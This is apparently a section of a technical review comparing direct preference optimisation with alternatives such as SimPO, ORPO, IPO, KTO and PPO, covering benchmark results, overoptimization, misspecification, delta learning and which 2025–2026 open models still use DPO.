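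ORPO did better against DPO as model size increased. On the Anthropic data, a reward model scored ORPO's answers higher than DPO's 42% of the time at 125 million parameters, 49% at 350 million and 71% at 1.3 billion. Hong and colleagues took this as a sign that ORPO scales well, but their larger DPO baselines were suspiciously weak. After SFT and DPO, their Llama 2 7B model gave answers that they could not evaluate, although the Tulu 2 team had successfully trained the same base model with DPO a few months earlier.

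### SimPO: scoring the average token

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) pointed out in *SimPO* that DPO scores a response relative to a reference model during training, but the trained model generates text without one. After DPO training, the chosen response had a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs.

Removing the reference model from DPO without changing anything else would create a problem with length, because longer responses tend to have lower total log-probabilities. Suppose the chosen response has 20 tokens and a total log-probability of −20, while the rejected response has 40 tokens and a total of −32. The chosen response has the higher total, even though its average per token is lower (−1.0 against −0.8). When the chosen response is longer, training on totals would force the model to inflate the probability of long text.

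Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) compares the averages and adds a target margin γ:

loss = −log σ(β · [average log-probability of chosen − average log-probability of rejected] − γ)

With β at 2 and γ at 1, the example gives 2 · (−0.2) − 1 = −1.4 and a loss of 1.62, so the pair produces a strong correction. To reach the margin, the chosen response's average log-probability per token would need to be 0.5 higher than the rejected response's. Like SimPO, Tulu 3's length-normalised DPO divides by length, but it keeps the reference model and has no margin.

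SimPO needs only preference pairs and one model, which usually starts from supervised fine-tuning. Its loss has no explicit term to keep the model close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data for this, and report that the measured KL divergence stayed low. They also found that answers first improved and then got worse as they raised the target reward margin.

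They compared the methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, starting from both base and instruction-tuned versions. The tests included AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical questions on which a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The Mistral results below are the percentage of comparisons each method won, with the AlpacaEval 2 scores adjusted for answer length.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, base | Arena-Hard, base | AlpacaEval 2, instruct | Arena-Hard, instruct |
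|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 16.2 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 5.6 | 24.5 | 17.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 20.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |

SimPO led all four comparisons among these methods, beating DPO by as much as 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. IPO, KTO and ORPO all trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and on the base model's Arena-Hard test, so the improvements their creators reported did not appear on these benchmarks. The methods scored about the same on MT-Bench.

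Meng and colleagues' best SimPO model, trained from Google's Gemma 2 9B, scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.1% for the original. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, it ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original, and by September 2024 it was first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The votes add human judgments to the results from benchmarks judged by GPT-4. But they compare the trained model with its starting point, not with a DPO model trained on the same data, so they support the whole training procedure more than the SimPO loss itself.

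### What happens when every method gets the same tuning?

Most of these results came from people presenting a new method, and new methods often get more careful tuning than their competitors. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried to remove that advantage. They compared eight methods, including DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO but not KTO, using the same SFT on the UltraChat dialogue dataset followed by preference training on UltraFeedback. For most methods they tried at least six values of β and three or four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

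In its original single-stage form, ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the SFT term and running SFT as a separate stage beforehand raised this to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. Adding a β setting helped further. Merging the two stages, ORPO's main selling point, had therefore hurt its performance. Merging also saves less than it seems to, since about 10% of the UltraChat data was enough for the methods to reach at least 95% of their full scores.

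With the rebuilt ORPO in place, the four methods scored as follows on three tasks:

| Method | Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 21.5 | 31.5 |

The summary scores are nearly identical. SimPO's lead of 2.5 points over DPO on Arena-Hard is smaller than in most of the SimPO paper's comparisons, and the confidence intervals overlap. On mathematics, where a program rather than a judge checks the answers, SimPO came last of the four. No method won consistently. Gorbatovski and colleagues write that no method did better than DPO after tuning, which slightly overstates their results, since they also name ORPO as the best overall on the 8B chat tests.

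IPO's results show how much tuning can matter. With Mistral 7B, UltraChat and UltraFeedback, Meng and colleagues measured 11.8% for IPO on AlpacaEval 2. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured 24.5% with the same base model and much the same data. That was the best result of any method in their test, and higher than the 21.5% Meng and colleagues reported for SimPO. Their best β for IPO was 0.001, which sets the target gap at 500 instead of the 5 in the worked example, a much looser restraint. DPO's best β ranged from 0.003 for chat at 8B to 0.1 for mathematics at 7B, so a comparison that fixes β at the usual 0.1 could easily misrank DPO.

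The choice between a pairwise and a pointwise loss did make a difference. DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO are pairwise, meaning that their losses depend on the difference between the two responses. The other four methods in the study are pointwise, meaning that they raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's separately. On Arena-Hard, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one with both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise methods waste some of a model's capacity on shifting the scores of both responses to a prompt together, which doesn't improve their order. KTO also treats each response separately, so it may share this weakness when pairs are available, but that needs a direct test.

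These findings and Meng and colleagues' own results fit Lambert's view that the model and data matter more than the algorithm. For Mistral 7B, replacing the base model and existing preference pairs with the instruction-tuned model and newly sampled pairs raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 11.7 points, while switching from DPO to SimPO added 5 or 6 points. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, DPO raised the score from 26.0% to 40.3% and SimPO raised it to 44.7%, so DPO achieved about three quarters of SimPO's gain.

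SimPO may still be worth trying for chat, where it has done well in both groups' experiments, though not in the Tulu 3 team's. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on fixed sets of pairs, so the ranking could differ for larger models or for training that keeps collecting new responses. For a developer who already has pairs and a working DPO setup, searching over β and the learning rate is probably a better first step than trying a new loss. The more dependable reasons to switch are practical, such as having only single ratings or too little memory for a reference model.

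| Method | Data | Reference model | Separate SFT stage | What the loss uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | Yes | Difference in log-ratios, with no upper limit |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | Yes | Difference in log-ratios, with a fixed target |
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Yes | Usually; optional for some larger models | Each log-ratio against the model's overall drift |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | Not in the original design, but it helps | SFT loss plus the difference in log-odds |
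| SimPO | Pairs | No | Yes | Difference in average log-probability per token, with a margin |

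## How does DPO compare with reinforcement learning, and where is it still used?

The Zephyr and Tulu 2 teams adopted DPO without running PPO, so they could not tell how much quality they were giving up by using the simpler method. Two studies in 2024 compared the two methods, and PPO did better in both.

### Two studies that favoured PPO

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 SFT model. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO. PPO used a reward model trained on the same preference pairs. Several of the researchers had built Tulu 2 with DPO, so they had no obvious reason to favour PPO. The scores below are averages over six skills, measured with 11 benchmarks. The SFT model scored 56.8.

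| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, while DPO led by 2.5 in truthfulness. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, which made both models much less safe than the SFT model. The choice of data mattered more than the algorithm, since DPO's scores differed by 6.3 points between the worst and best datasets. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models wrote out their reasoning far more often on mathematics problems, which may explain some of the gain.

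Xu, Fu and colleagues found a larger gap in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). When they trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. They then trained Code Llama 34B on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and DPO lowered it to zero. An iterative version of DPO, which trains on new samples from the model, reached 3.2%.

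DPO training broke the model, which scored zero because it had begun to write meaningless code. But DPO can help on tasks with checkable answers, since it clearly improved a 14B model's mathematics in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests.

PPO could also make a model worse. With Xu and colleagues' first PPO settings, the model scored 18.0% on the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model. They reached 44.4% after normalising the advantages (estimates of how much better each output did than expected), using much larger batches, and gradually updating the reference model towards the model being trained.

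### Why did Meta find the opposite?

Meta reported that DPO did better than PPO for Llama 3, especially at following instructions. Part of the explanation is probably that Meta collected new comparisons from recent Llama models over six rounds, while Ivison and colleagues used fixed datasets. In a safety experiment by Xu and colleagues, a model trained with DPO on existing pairs answered safely 71.8% of the time. One round of training on the model's own newly sampled responses raised this to 86.7%, and a second raised it to 99.7%, about the same as PPO. PPO's answers were still much more helpful, and in dialogue GPT-4 preferred PPO to iterative DPO by 36% to 28%.

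Tuning could explain the rest. If Xu and colleagues had kept their first PPO settings, iterative DPO would have beaten PPO on the introductory APPS problems, 34.2% to 18.0%. Each extra PPO run is expensive on a model the size of Meta's largest, which had 405 billion parameters, 12 times as many as the largest model Xu and colleagues used.

The benchmarks also differ. Meta singled out instruction-following, where Ivison and colleagues found an average difference of only 0.1 points between the methods. They found PPO's clearest advantage in coding. The findings are therefore compatible, since PPO may produce a somewhat better model for a team with the resources to tune it, while DPO may work better for other teams. Because Meta published no figures for its comparison, outsiders can't tell which difference mattered most.

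### The chosen response can become less probable

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so a log-ratio of −5 for the chosen response and −10 for the rejected one gives the same loss as the +2 and −3 in the earlier example. But at −5, the chosen response is about 150 times less probable than it was under the reference model.

When both responses in a pair become less probable, other responses must become more probable, possibly ones that nobody has rated. Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a 50% probability each and never produces C. The only preference pair says that A is better than B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once B has a probability of zero, even if A has fallen to 10% and C has risen to 90%. PPO can't reach this result, because its KL penalty would be infinite for a response that the reference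 model never gives.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, reply that it is often normal for the chosen responses to become less probable during training. If SFT has taught the reference model to write like the chosen responses, they are roughly typical samples from it. The average log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's is then approximately minus the KL divergence between the reference model and the trained one. A KL divergence is never negative, so this average has to fall as the trained model moves away from the reference. In their experiments, quality first improved as the chosen responses became less probable, then declined.

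This reply explains only moderate falls in the likelihood of chosen responses, and only when supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used responses similar to them. Zephyr's SFT data, for example, came from a different source than its preference pairs. Meta addressed the problem more directly by adding a likelihood term when training Llama 3.

Researchers were still working on the problem in September 2026. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained models for safety and saw a pronounced fall in the probability of preferred responses under DPO. Their DPO models resisted harmful requests well but also refused more harmless ones. They propose an extra penalty on each response:

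penalty = log cosh(log-ratio / 2)

The penalty is zero when the log-ratio is zero and grows in both directions. It totals 1.3 for log-ratios of +2 and −3, and 6.1 for −5 and −10, so the new loss differs between the two cases. Cherednichenko and Klypa report better results than DPO on both refusals and answer quality, but they ran DPO with its default settings and chose their own method's settings by experiment.

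### Are the model's own responses better training data?

As a model changes during DPO, the responses in the training data become less like the ones it would now write, so training does less to correct its current mistakes. Sampling new responses from the model during training, known as on-policy sampling, solves this but brings back some of the computation that DPO was meant to avoid.

On-policy data doesn't help every model. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's existing responses or new ones from the model itself. The same small ranking model labelled the preference pairs in both cases. The table shows length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2 after one round.

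| Model | Start | Existing responses | Model's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, SFT only | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Compared with existing responses, on-policy data gave Llama 3 three times the improvement but gave Zephyr less than half. But after a first round on existing responses, a second round on Zephyr's own responses raised its score from 20.8 to 33.3, while more existing data raised it only to 23.8. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model needs varied responses early in preference training and high-quality ones later. The evidence comes from one benchmark, and the changes for Phi-2 are small. Still, it supports starting a weak SFT model on existing pairs and sampling new ones once the model has improved.

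### Too much training makes the model worse

In RLHF, a model can keep earning higher scores from the reward model while its answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect it to avoid the problem.

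In a 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, which controls how strongly training keeps a model close to the reference model. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. When β was low, most runs peaked within the first quarter of an epoch. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO held up better than DPO and SLiC.

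The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF also fitted these results:

win rate = d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The win rate peaks when d equals exp(a/b − 1) and falls as d increases further. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than the exact formula.

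A developer can't find the peak in win rate from the usual training statistics. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. Developers can instead save several checkpoints and test the text each one generates. Correcting for length did not remove the problem.

Rafailov and colleagues blame the small number of responses in the data. The pairs cover a tiny fraction of what a model could write, and the loss places almost no restriction on the rest. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, add that DPO's built-in restraint approximates a KL penalty only near the reference model. Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

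weight = [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] · [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

If the log-ratios are +2 and −3, the weight is e⁻¹, or 0.37. If they are −5 and −10, the weight is e⁻¹⁵, less than one in a million, so a pair that the current model would almost never write has almost no influence. In effect, the weights make old data count as if the current model had sampled it. Nguyen and colleagues cap the weights to keep a few pairs from dominating training. They report less overoptimization than with DPO, especially when β is small, and the method needs no new sampling.

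### DPO's guarantee assumes an unlimited model

The proof that DPO and RLHF have the same solution assumes that training can set the probability of every response independently. A real language model has a limited number of parameters, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can therefore make a model worse, even with unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation.

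Their example has one prompt and three responses. A has a true reward of 1, B has 2 and C has 0. The model has a single adjustable number θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

A: e^θ, B: e^(−θ), C: 1

At θ = 0 all three responses are equally likely and the average reward is 1. The best response is B, so θ should become negative. Suppose, however, that almost all the preference pairs compare A with C. Because A is better than C, DPO tries to make A more likely than C, which it can do only by increasing θ, and this makes B less likely. With β at 2, θ settles near 0.5. The probability of B falls from 33% to 19%, and the average reward falls to 0.88. If most pairs had compared A with B, training would have lowered θ.

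In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) called this sensitivity to the data especially disturbing because developers generally can't predict whether the outcome will be good or bad.

The proposed correction, AuxDPO, gives each training response an additional adjustable number δ:

loss = −log σ(β · [log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected] + δ of chosen − δ of rejected) + penalty

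The δ values account for the parts of the reward that the model can't express, and the penalty keeps them from accounting for anything that should change the model. In the example, a δ of 1.5 for both A and B accounts for their wins over C. θ can then fit the comparison between A and B, and it moves to −0.25, which raises the average reward to 1.09.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The base model scored 25.4%, the DPO version 27.1% and the AuxDPO version 39.3%. The size of AuxDPO's gain is surprising because Ivison and colleagues found that preference training barely changed factual knowledge. Other groups should try to reproduce the result.

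The argument shows that DPO can fail in this way, but not how often it does. The mathematics covers small movements away from the reference model, where β is large. It also compares DPO with RLHF whose reward model has learned the true reward accurately. Real reward models have limited capacity and data too, so RLHF's advantage is likely to be smaller in practice.

### Reasoning models moved the effort to RLVR

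The larger change in DPO's position came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the final stage of Tulu 3's training. Because a program checks the answers, developers need no preference pairs and can train the model on its own attempts for as long as they can pay for computing. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, made RLVR the main part of post-training.

Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, from June 2026, describes a typical open recipe in 2024 as SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. After R1, DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then combining them through on-policy distillation, in which a general model writes responses and the relevant specialist's probabilities for each token serve as the training signal.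 Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2, DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra all use this method. The review also lists no DPO stage for GLM-5, which went through several stages of reinforcement learning with distillation across them, or for Kimi K2.5 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, whose recipes it describes as reinforcement learning without on-policy distillation from specialists.

Lambert and Timbers, his colleague at the Allen Institute for AI until that summer, offer different guesses about why DPO declined. Lambert thinks DPO is most useful after SFT on text from many other models, because that training leaves irregularities DPO can correct, and that laboratories generating better-matched data themselves have less to gain. Timbers suspects that fashion played a part, and notes that Nvidia reported large gains from an old-fashioned RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super. Neither guess is based on a direct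 test of adding DPO to a leading recipe.

### Delta learning and Olmo 3

Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, kept DPO as a training stage between SFT and RLVR. Its preference data drew on a finding in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) that the difference in quality between two responses can matter more than the quality of either one.

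In one experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on what remained. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the model's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, because it was imitating weaker models. Training the original model with DPO on the same pairs raised its score to 64.5.

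A simpler experiment shows more clearly that DPO learns the direction of the difference between chosen and rejected answers, and can go far beyond both. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about 6 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with 3 headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO with 3-heading answers as chosen and 2-heading answers as rejected raised it to 81, and almost every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs cut the number to 1.1.

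For the main test, Geng and colleagues replaced Tulu 3's preference data with chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. No judge checked which response was better.

| Model or training data | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, source of rejected responses | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, source of chosen responses | 57.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 57.2 |
| The same model after DPO on the Qwen pairs | 63.4 |
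| The same model after DPO on Tulu 3's own pairs | 63.0 |

Tulu 3's original data had required much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements. Labelling the larger model's answer as the better one, without a judge, worked because it usually was better, and GPT-4o agreed with these labels 80.5% of the time. Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Training moves the student toward the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one, which can improve the student even when both teachers are poor.

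Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, the benefit of a larger quality gap levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made Tulu 3 worse than it had been after SFT, and both the chosen and rejected responses became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers were so much better than Tulu 3's own that DPO was training it to avoid good behaviour. If so, likelihood displacement does the most harm when even the rejected response is excellent.

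According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 team applied DPO to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers, using pairs such as a Qwen3 32B response preferred over a Qwen3 0.6B response. They still used a judge for some of the data, but they included weak models in the pool and used the worst response as the rejected one.

In July, Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, described problems with the data and systems around DPO's loss, which itself may take only a few lines of code. Models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Some did better on hallucination tests while seeming to hallucinate more in ordinary use, which Geng and Lambert attributed to length bias. They also struggled to find the right mixture of prompts. One SFT model could score lower than another and still end up much better after DPO, so the team could not choose an SFT model by its score before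 DPO. Larger runs had faults in communication between processors and in how the software divided the model among them.

### Who still uses DPO?

Lambert's 2026 lecture lists four recent open model families with a DPO stage.

| Model | Date | What DPO is used for |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | July 2025 | Improving written reasoning after SFT |
| Olmo 3, Allen Institute for AI | November 2025 | Improving reasoning and answers before RLVR |
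| LFM2, Liquid AI | November 2025 | Length-normalised DPO on partly fresh responses before RLVR |
| Nemotron 3, Nvidia | December 2025 | One offline stage that combines DPO with a related loss, on data scored by a reward model |

Nvidia may already be moving away from DPO, since the recipe for the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra goes from SFT to distillation from specialist models. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineers to do something better. Lambert still expects it to be worth the compute for a small team building its first recipe.

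This evidence covers only developers who publish their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish full recipes for their closed models, so whether those models use DPO is unknown. DPO's absence from the leading open recipes is only weak evidence that closed models don't use it, because a company could use DPO for one specialist model or one narrow behaviour without mentioning it.
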